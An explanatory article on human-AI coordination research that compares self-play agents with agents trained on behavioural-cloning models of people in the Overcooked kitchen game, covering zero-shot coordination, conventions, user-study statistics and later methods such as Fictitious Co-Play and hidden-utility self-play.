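# Why models of human behaviour help AI systems coordinate with people, and when they can mislead

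## Why does an AI system need to predict what its human partner will do?

Human–AI coordination is a field of artificial intelligence research on how a machine, such as a household robot or the computer-controlled player in a cooperative video game, can work with a person on the same task. The machine's best move depends on what the person does next. If a robot fetches a plate when its owner is already fetching one, the trip is wasted, even though fetching a plate was sensible. The machine therefore has to act on some expectation about the person, and researchers disagree about where that expectation should come from. Some build it from records of how people behave. Others think a machine can do without such records if it practises with enough other machines or in enough different settings.

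Here, "expectation" means only the partner behaviour assumed in the machine's training or planning, whether or not anyone wrote that assumption down. Researchers study such assumptions mostly in games, because games have fixed rules and scores.

### The team's expected reward

In a two-player game that runs in steps, both players pick an action at each step, and the rules then determine the next situation and the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies too. Someone who turns left at a certain junction 70% of the time and right otherwise has a policy of 0.7 left and 0.3 right there. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, so one player's mistake lowers everyone's reward.

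Write π for the agent's policy and μ for the human's. The team's expected reward is then

V(π, μ) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent draws from π, bₜ is the action the human draws from μ, and R is the reward they share. The sum runs over all steps of the game, and E is the average over all randomness, including both players' random choices. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity under a different letter.

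V needs two policies before it yields a number. Nobody can say how good an agent is at a common-payoff game without saying who its partner is. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner:

BR(μ) = the π that makes V(π, μ) as large as possible

If designers could predict accurately what people will do in any situation, coordination with people would reduce to computing this best response, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In practice nobody has μ. What a designer can have is a *human model*, a policy that stands in for the person while the agent trains or plans. It may come from data or from a set of rules that somebody wrote by hand. Call it μ̂. The agent maximises V(π, μ̂), but once it meets a real person its score is V(π, μ), and the price of the wrong model is

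V(BR(μ), μ) − V(BR(μ̂), μ)

This difference is never negative. It is zero when the model is exact, and it can also be zero when the model's errors don't change the best response. For example, mispredicting which foot a person puts forward first may do no harm.

Many agents have no explicit human model because their designers train them by *self-play*, with copies of themselves as partners. In the notation above, self-play searches for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximises V(π₁, π₂). The designer then keeps π₁ and replaces π₂ with a person. This makes π₂ an implicit human model, and often a bad one, as Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, the paper that prompted much of the later work.

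### Why the same mistake helps in one game and hurts in another

Self-play has nevertheless produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, and some of those programs never saw a human game in training. Carroll and colleagues use two very small games to explain why such programs could win without data on how people play. In both games, the agent (AI) first goes left or right. The human (H) then goes left or right, and the game ends with a reward.

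The first is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The agent therefore assumes H will choose the reply that leaves the agent with the least. Under that assumption, it would get 3 by going right and less by going left, so it goes right. H then mistakenly picks the other branch, and the agent gets 7 instead of the 3 it had planned for.

The second game has the same shape, but the players share a payoff, so both want the highest number, 8. They can reach it only if the agent moves left, so it does, relying on H to complete the plan. H makes a mistake in this game too, and the team receives 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

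The two trees illustrate a general rule. Let v be the reward that an agent can secure in a zero-sum game against the strongest possible opponent, and let π* be the policy that secures it. Then V(π*, μ) ≥ v for every opponent μ, because no opponent can do more damage than the strongest one. In a common-payoff game, let π* and μ* instead be the best pair of policies. Then V(π*, μ) ≤ V(π*, μ*) for every partner μ, because no partner can improve on the best pair. An agent that follows π* therefore gets at least its planned reward in the zero-sum game (the 3 in the first tree) and at most its planned reward in the common-payoff game (the 8 in the second).

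The worst-case guarantee explains much of the success of self-play in competitive games. In two-player zero-sum games, sound self-play methods converge to a policy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. But the guarantee applies only to the exact policy, which a trained program approximates. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97% of games, although it was running at a superhuman level. The opponents won by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered, not by playing good Go. So an unusual opponent can be dangerous even in competition, but finding one takes a deliberate search, while in a common-payoff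 game an ordinary slip by a partner is enough to cause trouble.

Whether the agent should go left in the second tree depends on how likely H is to slip. Let p be the probability that H makes the mistake after the agent goes left. Going left is worth 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p. Suppose going right earns a guaranteed 5 (a number invented for illustration). The agent should then go right when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. An agent trained on the assumption that p = 0 will always go left, however often people slip. A rough estimate of p would be enough to correct this, which is one reason even a crude human model can be useful.

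### Perfect partners and arbitrary habits

The agent in the second tree assumed that its partner would play optimally. Self-play encourages this assumption because the agent trains with a copy of itself that improves at the same rate. By the end of training, the copy rarely hesitates or forgets anything, unlike a human partner.

Self-play also assumes that the partner will make the same choice when a task has several equally good solutions, and this can fail even with a partner who never makes a mistake. Many such tasks work only if both players choose the same solution, and a settled choice among the solutions is called a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes its definition from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a convention is a regularity that sustains itself and resolves a coordination problem among alternatives.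 Driving on the left is a convention because it is better than driving on the right only when other drivers do it too.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. Two robots that train together settle on one side and never crash, but chance determines which side they settle on. When robots from two separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time, although each plays its part of an optimal solution. Optimal players in two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all optimal policies in those games are interchangeable.

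Hu and colleagues give an even simpler example. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and each earns a point if they pull the same one. Two copies trained by self-play agree on a lever and always earn the point. Strangers with nothing to go on can do no better than pick at random, which earns 0.1 on average. If a match on one lever is worth only 0.9, self-play ignores that lever because the other nine are worth more. Strangers who choose at random among those nine match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average, while strangers who both choose the 0.9 lever earn 0.9. Choosing that lever therefore scores slightly worse in training but about eight times better when strangers first meet.

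The lever game leaves out cues that people could use to coordinate. Real levers have positions and perhaps colours, and people may well favour the first or the middle one. Hu and colleagues exclude such cues on purpose, and they mention the old puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. The friends need to draw on what they both know about New York, because reasoning about the payoffs alone can't tell them where to go. Language is the clearest example of such shared knowledge. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power. In the card game Hanabi, agents have likewise settled on meanings for hints that no human partner would guess.

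Correcting the two assumptions requires different information. A robot that knows people are slow and make errors can correct the first, but it still won't know which way they swerve. If it knows only which way they swerve, it will know little about how often they forget to. A record of actual human behaviour contains both kinds of information, which is the basic argument for learning from people.

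Predicting a partner's actions matters most in *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner at the first meeting, without practising together. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the term, defined it strictly. In their setting, separate designers may agree on a learning method but not on the policies it produces, and they have no data about each other's agents. A car maker whose vehicles meet another firm's vehicles on the road is in roughly that position. The strict definition rules out a human model, because such a model is built from data about the partner. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses this definition. Much of the literature on human partners uses the term more loosely, for any first meeting with a stranger, and the sections below do the same. The usual quick test is *cross-play*, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs and compare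 their score with each agent's score with its own training partner.

Partners can score poorly in cross-play because they face unfamiliar situations, even when their conventions don't clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb then lights up, odd for one animal and even for the other whichever button she chose, so Bob can identify the animal without any prior agreement with Alice. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped partners, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had seen every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The distinction between unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions matters for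 the game that supplies most of the evidence.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues wanted a task that was hard to coordinate but easy to simulate, so they built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Their version is a small grid seen from above, with two cooks. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. In the 2019 experiments, which compared self-play agents with agents trained on a human model, a round lasted 400 steps.

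Each player has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the square the player faces. It picks up an onion or a dish from a dispenser, and it can put one down on a counter. Both players see the whole kitchen at all times, so neither has information the other lacks. According to *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this is a reason to use the game, because whatever goes wrong between the players comes from the partner's behaviour and not from missing information.

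One scene from the kitchen shows how assuming a perfect partner can lead to poor coordination. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the human to turn round and fetch the onion while the agent takes a dish and serves the soup. But the human is right beside the dishes and is probably about to pick one up. An agent that expects optimal play will still head for its own dish dispenser, so both cooks end up after the same soup and the other pot stays short of an onion.

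Researchers have used the same five kitchen layouts ever since. The scores below come from Gessler and colleagues, who trained ten self-play agents separately for each layout. The self-play column gives the average reward when an agent plays with a copy of itself, and the cross-play column gives the average when it plays with agents from the other training runs.

| Layout | What the players have to coordinate | Self-play | Cross-play |
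|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Movement in a tight shared space, where collisions are easy | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, since each player is better placed for some of them | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | The direction of travel round a single loop of free squares | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan for handing things over, since neither player can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
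| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter, which beats carrying them round it but is not obvious | 163 | 59 |

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) classifies the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring layouts as low-level coordination problems, in which the players must keep out of each other's way, and Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit as high-level ones, in which they must divide the work. In Forced Coordination, the players have separate jobs and both jobs are necessary, so the pair can work only as fast as the weaker player.

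Coordination Ring is the closest case to the swerving robots. Carroll and colleagues noticed that for any given part of the task their self-play agents usually relied on movement in only one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Human players had no such preference, so agent and human kept colliding until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages the self-play agents had learned to use only the upper of two pots, so they waited beside it while the human filled the lower one. The table does not show this second problem, since all ten agents of Gessler and colleagues worked well with one another in that kitchen. Cross-play between machines can therefore miss a difficulty that appears as soon as a person joins in.

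Gessler and colleagues doubt that the large gaps in the other three kitchens come mainly from conventions. They trained a second set of agents, still by self-play, but started the practice rounds from situations that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Although the agents never practised with a stranger, their average cross-play score in Counter Circuit rose from 59 to 140, and in Forced Coordination the gap between self-play and cross-play nearly disappeared. This suggests that most of the loss came from situations the agents had never seen, as with Bob and the bulbs. They conclude that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

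That seems right for conventions that carry hidden meanings, which partners hardly need when the whole kitchen is visible, but it is less clear for ordinary working habits. Zhang and colleagues took a group of self-play agents, each trained on a wide range of kitchens, and placed them in the same spot in Counter Circuit, just below a pot and holding an onion. Some mostly moved left, while others mostly moved up or used the pot. A partner in that kitchen still has to work out which of these habits its teammate has.

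## How is an agent trained on a model of people, and how much does it gain?

The most direct way to learn a human partner's likely habits is to record people doing the task. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in the five Overcooked kitchens, built a human model from the recordings and trained an agent as a best response to that model. They compared this *human-aware* agent with agents trained only with other machines, first in simulation and then with 60 people.

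The idea that a machine should not treat people as perfect planners was already familiar in robotics. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, called the idea well studied and asked what was new. In a reply published by NeurIPS, the researchers said nobody could have known in advance that self-play would fall short. They pointed out that programs trained without human data had already played alongside people in the team video games Dota and Quake, and that audiences at talks on other methods kept asking whether self-play would solve the problem. The paper suggests that those programs may have helped their teams through individual skill, with little coordination. The reviewer accepted that the question deserved a fresh look for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards.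 The study could add a measurement of how much a human model helps such an agent.

### Cloning a player from recorded games

*Behavioural cloning* turns recordings into a policy. Each recorded moment becomes an example that pairs the situation a person faced with the action they took, and a program learns to predict the action from the situation. Overcooked has six actions, so this is a classification problem with six possible answers. Training doesn't use rewards, and the clone does what people did, including their mistakes.

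Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had them play games of about 1,200 steps. They dropped games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than one person could have scored alone, roughly estimated. That cut-off ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. They kept 12 games in Forced Coordination, 15 in Counter Circuit, 16 each in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and 17 in Asymmetric Advantages.

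For each kitchen, the researchers randomly divided the games into two halves and trained a separate clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone as its human model. The other clone, the *proxy human*, stood in for people when the researchers tested the agent. Each game has two players and so yields two sets of examples, for a total of about 36,000 examples per kitchen. Each clone therefore had about 18,000. The researchers trained it on 85% of these and used the rest to check its predictions.

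The clone itself is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Its input is a list of 64 numbers that the researchers designed by hand. Most of them give the position, relative to the player, of things that matter in the game: the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving hatch, and the nearest pot in each state from empty to ready. The rest describe where the player stands, which way the player faces and whether there is an empty counter alongside. The output is a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network to lower its *cross-entropy loss*:

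L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log μ̂(bᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded situation, bᵢ is the action the person took in it, and N is the number of examples. An example adds nothing to the sum if the clone gave the person's action a probability of 1. It adds 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, so confident mistakes add the most.

The raw clones tended to get stuck. Two of them might walk into each other over and over without changing anything in the kitchen. The researchers added a rule by hand that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. They also trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand so that the proxy human scored slightly higher than the training model. A clone usually plays somewhat worse than the people it copies, so they wanted the training model to play somewhat worse than the proxy that stood in for real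 people.

Most clones, when paired with themselves, scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Niemantsverdriet (2023), in *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked*, rebuilt the clones from the same recordings and found that they were weak in the same two kitchens. Varying the list of input features from 50 to 204 numbers brought no significant improvement. Two versions that also received both players' last five actions did considerably worse with a self-play agent and with a scripted one, because they had learned to rely on sequences of actions that only people produce. Niemantsverdriet blamed the recordings, saying that there were too few to support more features and that they showed too little skilled play.

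Hand-made features matter more than their description suggests. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) did without them because they wanted one clone that could play in any of about ten trillion kitchens, and no short list of features would suit every kitchen. The "person" in their experiments was a simulated player whose settings they had partly fitted to human data. They gave the clone the whole grid as input and trained it on 20 games, each from a different kitchen. Paired with a copy of itself, it never delivered a soup. A second clone learned from the same games but started from the weights of a self-play agent instead of random ones. It could do the task, and its play looked the most human of the models they tried.

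Yet the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy loss. Overcooked runs fast, and people choose "stay put" in about 55% of steps, so a clone can predict well on average by giving that action a high probability. A clone that ignored the kitchen and always gave 55% to staying put and 9% to each of the other five actions would have a loss of about 1.41. That is well below the 1.79 of a clone that gives all six actions the same chance, but the clone would be useless as a cook. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a human model behaves like a person over a whole game.

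### Training the agent with the clone as its partner

Once the clone is fixed, the game for two players becomes a game for one. From the agent's side, the partner's moves are simply part of how the kitchen changes, like the soup cooking. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s turns into s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. An agent whose partner is the clone then faces a kitchen that changes according to

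T̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ̂(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

which is the average over everything the clone might do at that moment. Yang and colleagues call this step embedding the human model in the environment. The best policy for the one-player game is the best response to the clone, and any method for learning a one-player game can look for it. A reviewer used the same picture to explain the trouble with self-play. Practising with the wrong kind of partner amounts to practising in a world with the wrong dynamics, so in theory, the reviewer wrote, it is no surprise that a faithful human model does better.

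Carroll and colleagues searched for the best response with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent plays many rounds, and PPO makes the actions that earned more reward than expected more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. A soup takes a long chain of correct actions, so an agent that starts with random moves would almost never earn a reward. The researchers therefore gave small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, for picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and for lifting a soup out with a dish, and reduced these to zero during training. Unlike the clone, the agent received the full grid as input.

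Training with the clone from the start worked badly in most kitchens. A competent clone can make soups by itself, so the agent settled for letting it do so and didn't learn to cook. The researchers solved this by first training the agent with copies of itself (self-play), then gradually switching to the clone. In Coordination Ring, the agent trained only in self-play for the first 2 million steps. The share of self-play then fell steadily to half at 4 million steps and zero at 6 million, after which the agent trained only with the clone. Forced Coordination did not need this schedule, because neither player can earn anything there while the other is idle.

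### Results with the proxy human

In simulation, every agent played rounds of 400 steps with the proxy human. The researchers compared the human-aware agent with several others. One had trained by self-play, and another by *population-based training*, in which three agents practise in all possible pairs and an altered copy of the best one regularly replaces the worst. A third, the imitation agent, was the training clone put in the agent's place. The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy human itself as partner. No real designer could do this, because it requires the exact policy of the person the agent will meet.

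The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy human they had trouble matching even the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better with the proxy human than either of them and came closer to the gold standard. The imitation agent's results usually fell between theirs and the human-aware agent's.

The gold standard approximates the best response to the proxy as closely as training allowed. The gap between its score and the human-aware agent's therefore measures how much is lost by training with the wrong model of the partner, with the proxy standing in for the real person. The gap between the self-play agent and the human-aware agent measures how much the recordings helped. Two self-play agents together also scored more than the gold standard did with the proxy, because the proxy has limited skill and no partner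 can make up for that. Without the gold standard, the entire drop in the self-play agent's score could have been attributed to clumsy human play.

The comparison is exact only if training finds the best policies, and at least once it did not. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a team that included the proxy human beat a team of two self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that the proxy's role there is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

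In *Smart Team Play*, Moreira-Kanaley (2022) repeated the simulation in two of the kitchens, using the original recordings and settings, with three training runs per agent. The scores are average rewards with the proxy human across the two starting positions, and each soup is worth 20 points.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |
| Population-trained | 70 | 110 |
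| Imitation (the clone itself) | 127 | 59 |
| Human-aware | 129 | 127 |

For comparison, the population-trained agent scored 200 and 207 points in the two kitchens when paired with a copy of itself. The human-aware agent scored 61 points more than the self-play agent in one kitchen and 70 more in the other, or roughly three extra soups a round.

The row for imitation helps separate two possible sources of the gain, acting like a person and responding to one. One of the 2019 reviewers thought imitation an inappropriate baseline because the agent's task is to work with a person, not to act like one. In Asymmetric Advantages, copying people helped almost as much as responding to them. Each cook there can make soups in a separate area, so a partner that plays in an ordinary human way does little harm. In Coordination Ring, where two cooks with human habits can still block each other on a narrow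 loop, the imitation agent did no better than self-play, and the whole gain came from training a response to the human model.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) reproduced the main result in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, where they built their own version of the method to compare with an approach that needs no recordings. They used a different learning algorithm, gave their agents a picture of the kitchen centred on the player, and recorded only five human games per kitchen. When paired with a proxy human, their human-aware agent again scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, averaged over the five kitchens. Their clones, like the earlier ones, were weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

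The gain depends on having a usable clone. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on their clone without hand-made features, the one that never delivered a soup, it did worse with the simulated person than a plain self-play agent did. An agent trained on the improved clone did better than self-play in almost all of their test kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. They concluded that, in Overcooked, designers without a good enough human model may do well to assume that people play optimally. Carroll and colleagues' experiment with a planning agent also suggests that the quality of the model matters, since the planner did well when it had the proxy's exact policy but could get stuck in loops when it had only the clone's.

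All these simulations favour the human-aware agent in one respect. The clone and the proxy human are built from the same pool of players by the same method, including the rule for getting unstuck, so they resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is very likely true of their clone. Proxy humans are still a common test. Zhang and colleagues used a cloned one in 2026, alongside a study with 73 people. None of the six earlier methods in their comparison trains an agent on a human model.

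### The study with real people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 new participants on Mechanical Turk, aged 20 to 59. In this *between-subjects* design, each person played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-aware), for 400 steps per kitchen. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

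To test whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The analysis accounted for the kitchen and for which cook the person controlled. The kind of agent had a significant effect on reward, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the human-aware agent beat self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, the human-aware agent and a person also earned significantly more reward than two people playing together. The researchers did not test the imitation agent with people, but they inferred that the human-aware agent would have beaten it in those kitchens too, because a clone rarely outplays the people it copies.

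The evidence is weaker than these p-values make it look. The 224 in the test must refer to games, because only 60 people took part. Games played by the same person are not independent, since someone quick with a keyboard will do well in every kitchen. Treating them as independent overstates the certainty of the results. With three kinds of agent, each comparison is between two groups of about 20 people.

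The researchers also excluded faulty recordings and games in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, 41 by their count. They suspected that these people, who knew their partner was a machine, were trying to find out where it would break. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over population-based training held, but the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The overall effect shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10, which the appendix reports as p < .01, although an F of that size corresponds to about .018. The exclusion is defensible because somebody who isn't trying to cook reveals little about coordination. But people who test a new machine are also users, and whether the advantage over self-play, the paper's central comparison, is significant depends on whether their games are included.

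Reviewers of the paper by Carroll and colleagues raised two further points about the evidence. One noted that the agents' error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens, and asked whether the test could distinguish between kitchens. The published test reports a single effect across all five, so it supports the claim that the human-aware agent is better overall but doesn't show in which kitchens. Another reviewer suspected that the recorded players had met the kitchens in a fixed order and so had more practice by the later ones. The study with people used the same order as the recordings. This doesn't favour any agent, because all three groups followed that order, but it does make comparisons between kitchens less reliable. The first reviewer also wanted larger studies in more varied settings, and some way to know beforehand when a human model wouldn't help. According to the conference's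 summary of the reviews, all three reviewers still rated the paper's contributions highly.

### Why the gain shrank, and why a poor model still helped

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is mainly because people adapt, which the proxy human cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried its soup to the hatch by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, and participants learned to keep clear. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeatedly with a trained agent made a growing share of the deliveries. This kind of adaptation helps the self-play agent more because its habits are stranger, so it narrows the gap between the two agents.

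Other parts of the set-up may have contributed. The recordings came from pairs who had passed a minimum score, but the researchers screened the new participants for cooperation, not skill, so the clone may have played better than some of the people it stood in for. The study also used early versions of the agents. The researchers later improved the training settings and updated the simulation results but did not repeat the study with people, so the simulation results and the results with people come from different agents.

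The clone predicted real participants much less well than it predicted the proxy human. It still helped because it replaced a worse model of people, the self-play agent's own policy, which had filled that role implicitly. Carroll and colleagues tested how well each policy predicted what participants did in the recorded human–AI games. The clones were decent predictors, while the self-play and population-trained policies were poor ones.

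Much of the difference comes from overconfidence. A fully trained self-play policy often gives nearly all the probability to one action, so the loss is very large when the person does something else. The researchers had to set a floor of 0.001 under every predicted probability to keep the numbers manageable. Even with the floor, a confident miss gives a loss of 6.9, while a policy that gave all six actions equal probability would have a loss of only 1.8 each time. The clone could improve on the self-play policy without being accurate, as long as it gave a reasonable probability to the things people do, such as filling the other pot or coming round the loop the other way.

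The pattern across kitchens fits this account. The human-aware agent beat both rivals, as well as pairs of people, in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. Carroll and colleagues write that both the clone and the reinforcement learning had worked well in those cases. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent had again trained with the wrong expectations, and its advantage disappeared. From the other starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the training went wrong and the agent left most of the work to its partner. The researchers present these explanations as speculation. Five kitchens, each with its own difficulties, are too few to show that the quality of the clone decides the size of the gain.

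### How the human-aware agent played

The researchers also watched the games, and they label their observations as speculation too. In Asymmetric Advantages, the human-aware agent used both pots, depending on the situation, unlike the self-play agent.

In Coordination Ring, the agent could either lead or follow. When carrying a dish to collect a finished soup, it kept to the shorter way round, even with a person in its path. When bringing onions to the pots, if either direction would do, it tended to take whichever suited the person's route.

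The agent's policy was fixed during a game, although Carroll and colleagues describe this behaviour as adaptive. The agent responded to the person's position and movements because the clone it trained with had sometimes gone one way and sometimes the other. The clone never changed its habits in response to its partner, so the agent could not learn from it that a person might. A clone that goes both ways also takes the agent into situations that a self-play partner never would, and the researchers could not rule out that this variety helped more than any likeness to people.

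## Is human data needed, or is variety in training enough?

If variety alone explains the human-aware agent's advantage, designers don't need recordings of people. Any training partner that leads the agent into as many unfamiliar situations as a clone does should work just as well, even if it barely resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues could not rule this out, and several research groups have since tried to replace the clone with partners that a computer can generate in bulk.

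Gessler and colleagues came closest to testing the idea in isolation. They started self-play rounds from situations that had come up between strangers, which changed the situations without changing the partners. The agents got no extra practice overall, so the improvement in cross-play came from the situations. In Coordination Ring, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 118 points to 71, but it was still wider than in any other kitchen. Direction of travel matters most in that kitchen, and an agent that has seen more situations still doesn't know which way a stranger will go.

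All the partners in that experiment were machines, but Gessler and colleagues also played with the 2019 agents through a public web page and found that the human-aware agents were fragile too. In Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen, a person could stop any of the agents from making progress by putting dishes on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Training with a clone had evidently exposed them to only a small part of what a person might do.

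### Practising with many artificial partners

A *partner population* is a set of different artificial partners that an agent trains with. Strouse and colleagues used one in *Fictitious Co-Play*, the best-known method that uses no human data. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting weights. Because the agents never trained together, they could settle on different habits, such as different directions round the loop. Strouse and colleagues kept three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. This gave 96 partners, ranging from unskilled to expert.

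The final agent trained with partners drawn at random from this population. If μₖ is the k-th partner and K is 96, the agent maximises

(1/K) Σₖ V(π, μₖ)

The partners no longer learned at this stage, so the agent had to do all the adapting. Nobody told it which partner it had, but it could use its memory of the round so far to work out whether the partner was skilled and which way the partner tended to go.

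The agent and the proxy human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per 540-step round. When the researchers left out the two earlier copies of each training partner, the average fell to 4.7. Varying the training partners' neural networks instead raised it only to 7.0. The number of training partners mattered much less. With only four self-play agents, each at three stages of training, the team still delivered 8.4 soups, and using more than 32 agents brought no clear improvement.

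Training with 12 partners of mixed skill therefore helped far more than training with 32 experts whose habits may have differed. In these kitchens, most of the gain seems to have come from dropping the assumption that partners play perfectly, rather than the assumption that they share the agent's habits.

Variety in training partners and likeness to people can overlap. Strouse and colleagues noticed that human players spend most of a round standing still, which fully trained self-play partners rarely do. Agents trained with the clone or with the mixed population had seen such behaviour. An untrained network is unlike a person in most respects, but, like a slow person, it is a partner the agent can't rely on. The early copies may have helped because they were varied or because they happened to resemble people in this way.

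Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Each participant played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each kitchen, with agents from every training method. The analysis allowed for differences between participants, which the 2019 analysis apparently did not. Participants made significantly more deliveries with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the human-aware agent (p < .001), and the human-aware agent again did better than the self-play agent (p < .001).

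Participants also said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over the human-aware agent, though the difference was barely significant (p = .047). They preferred the human-aware agent to one trained in a population of 32 agents that all learned together (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Training on human data may have made the agent more pleasant to work with in ways that the score did not measure.

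### Was the human-aware agent a fair opponent?

The human-aware agent in this comparison was trained using little human data. For each kitchen, its clone learned from half of five recorded games, compared with half of 12 to 17 games in 2019. Strouse and colleagues report 12,000 steps of data per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the earlier work. But their figure may cover all five games, since five games of 1,200 steps with two players each give 12,000 examples. If so, each clone learned from about 6,000 examples, a third as many as in 2019.

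The researchers saw no noticeable difference in how well their clones played, and the clones were of some use, since the human-aware agent clearly beat self-play. Still, it is unclear from this study whether 15 games per kitchen would have closed the gap. Recording the 25 missing games would have taken only about 100 minutes of play at the speed of the study with people, whereas each of the 32 partners needed a billion steps of simulated training.

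The agents also differed in how many partners they trained with. The human-aware agent had a single clone in each kitchen, while its rival had 96 machine partners. All agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network, so the study isolates the effect of the training partners. But it doesn't isolate the effect of where those partners came from, because their number differed too. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by training with several clones, which other researchers had already tried in simulation.

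### Partners with tastes of their own

Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play has been trained, fully or partly, to maximise the game's reward, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more steps because the tomatoes are far away. All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play population therefore learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent that trained with them. When a person decided to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

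Yu and colleagues' remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each training partner a private reward. The partner maximises the private reward while its teammate maximises the ordinary one. The private reward has the form

R_w(s, a, b) = w · φ(s, a, b)

where φ lists which events have just happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and w gives each event a weight. A partner with a negative weight on onions will avoid them. The researchers draw many sets of weights at random and train a partner for each. They then discard near-duplicates, keeping partners that differ most in how often they trigger each event. The final agent trains with this population but earns only the ordinary reward, so it learns to get soups delivered despite its partner's tastes.

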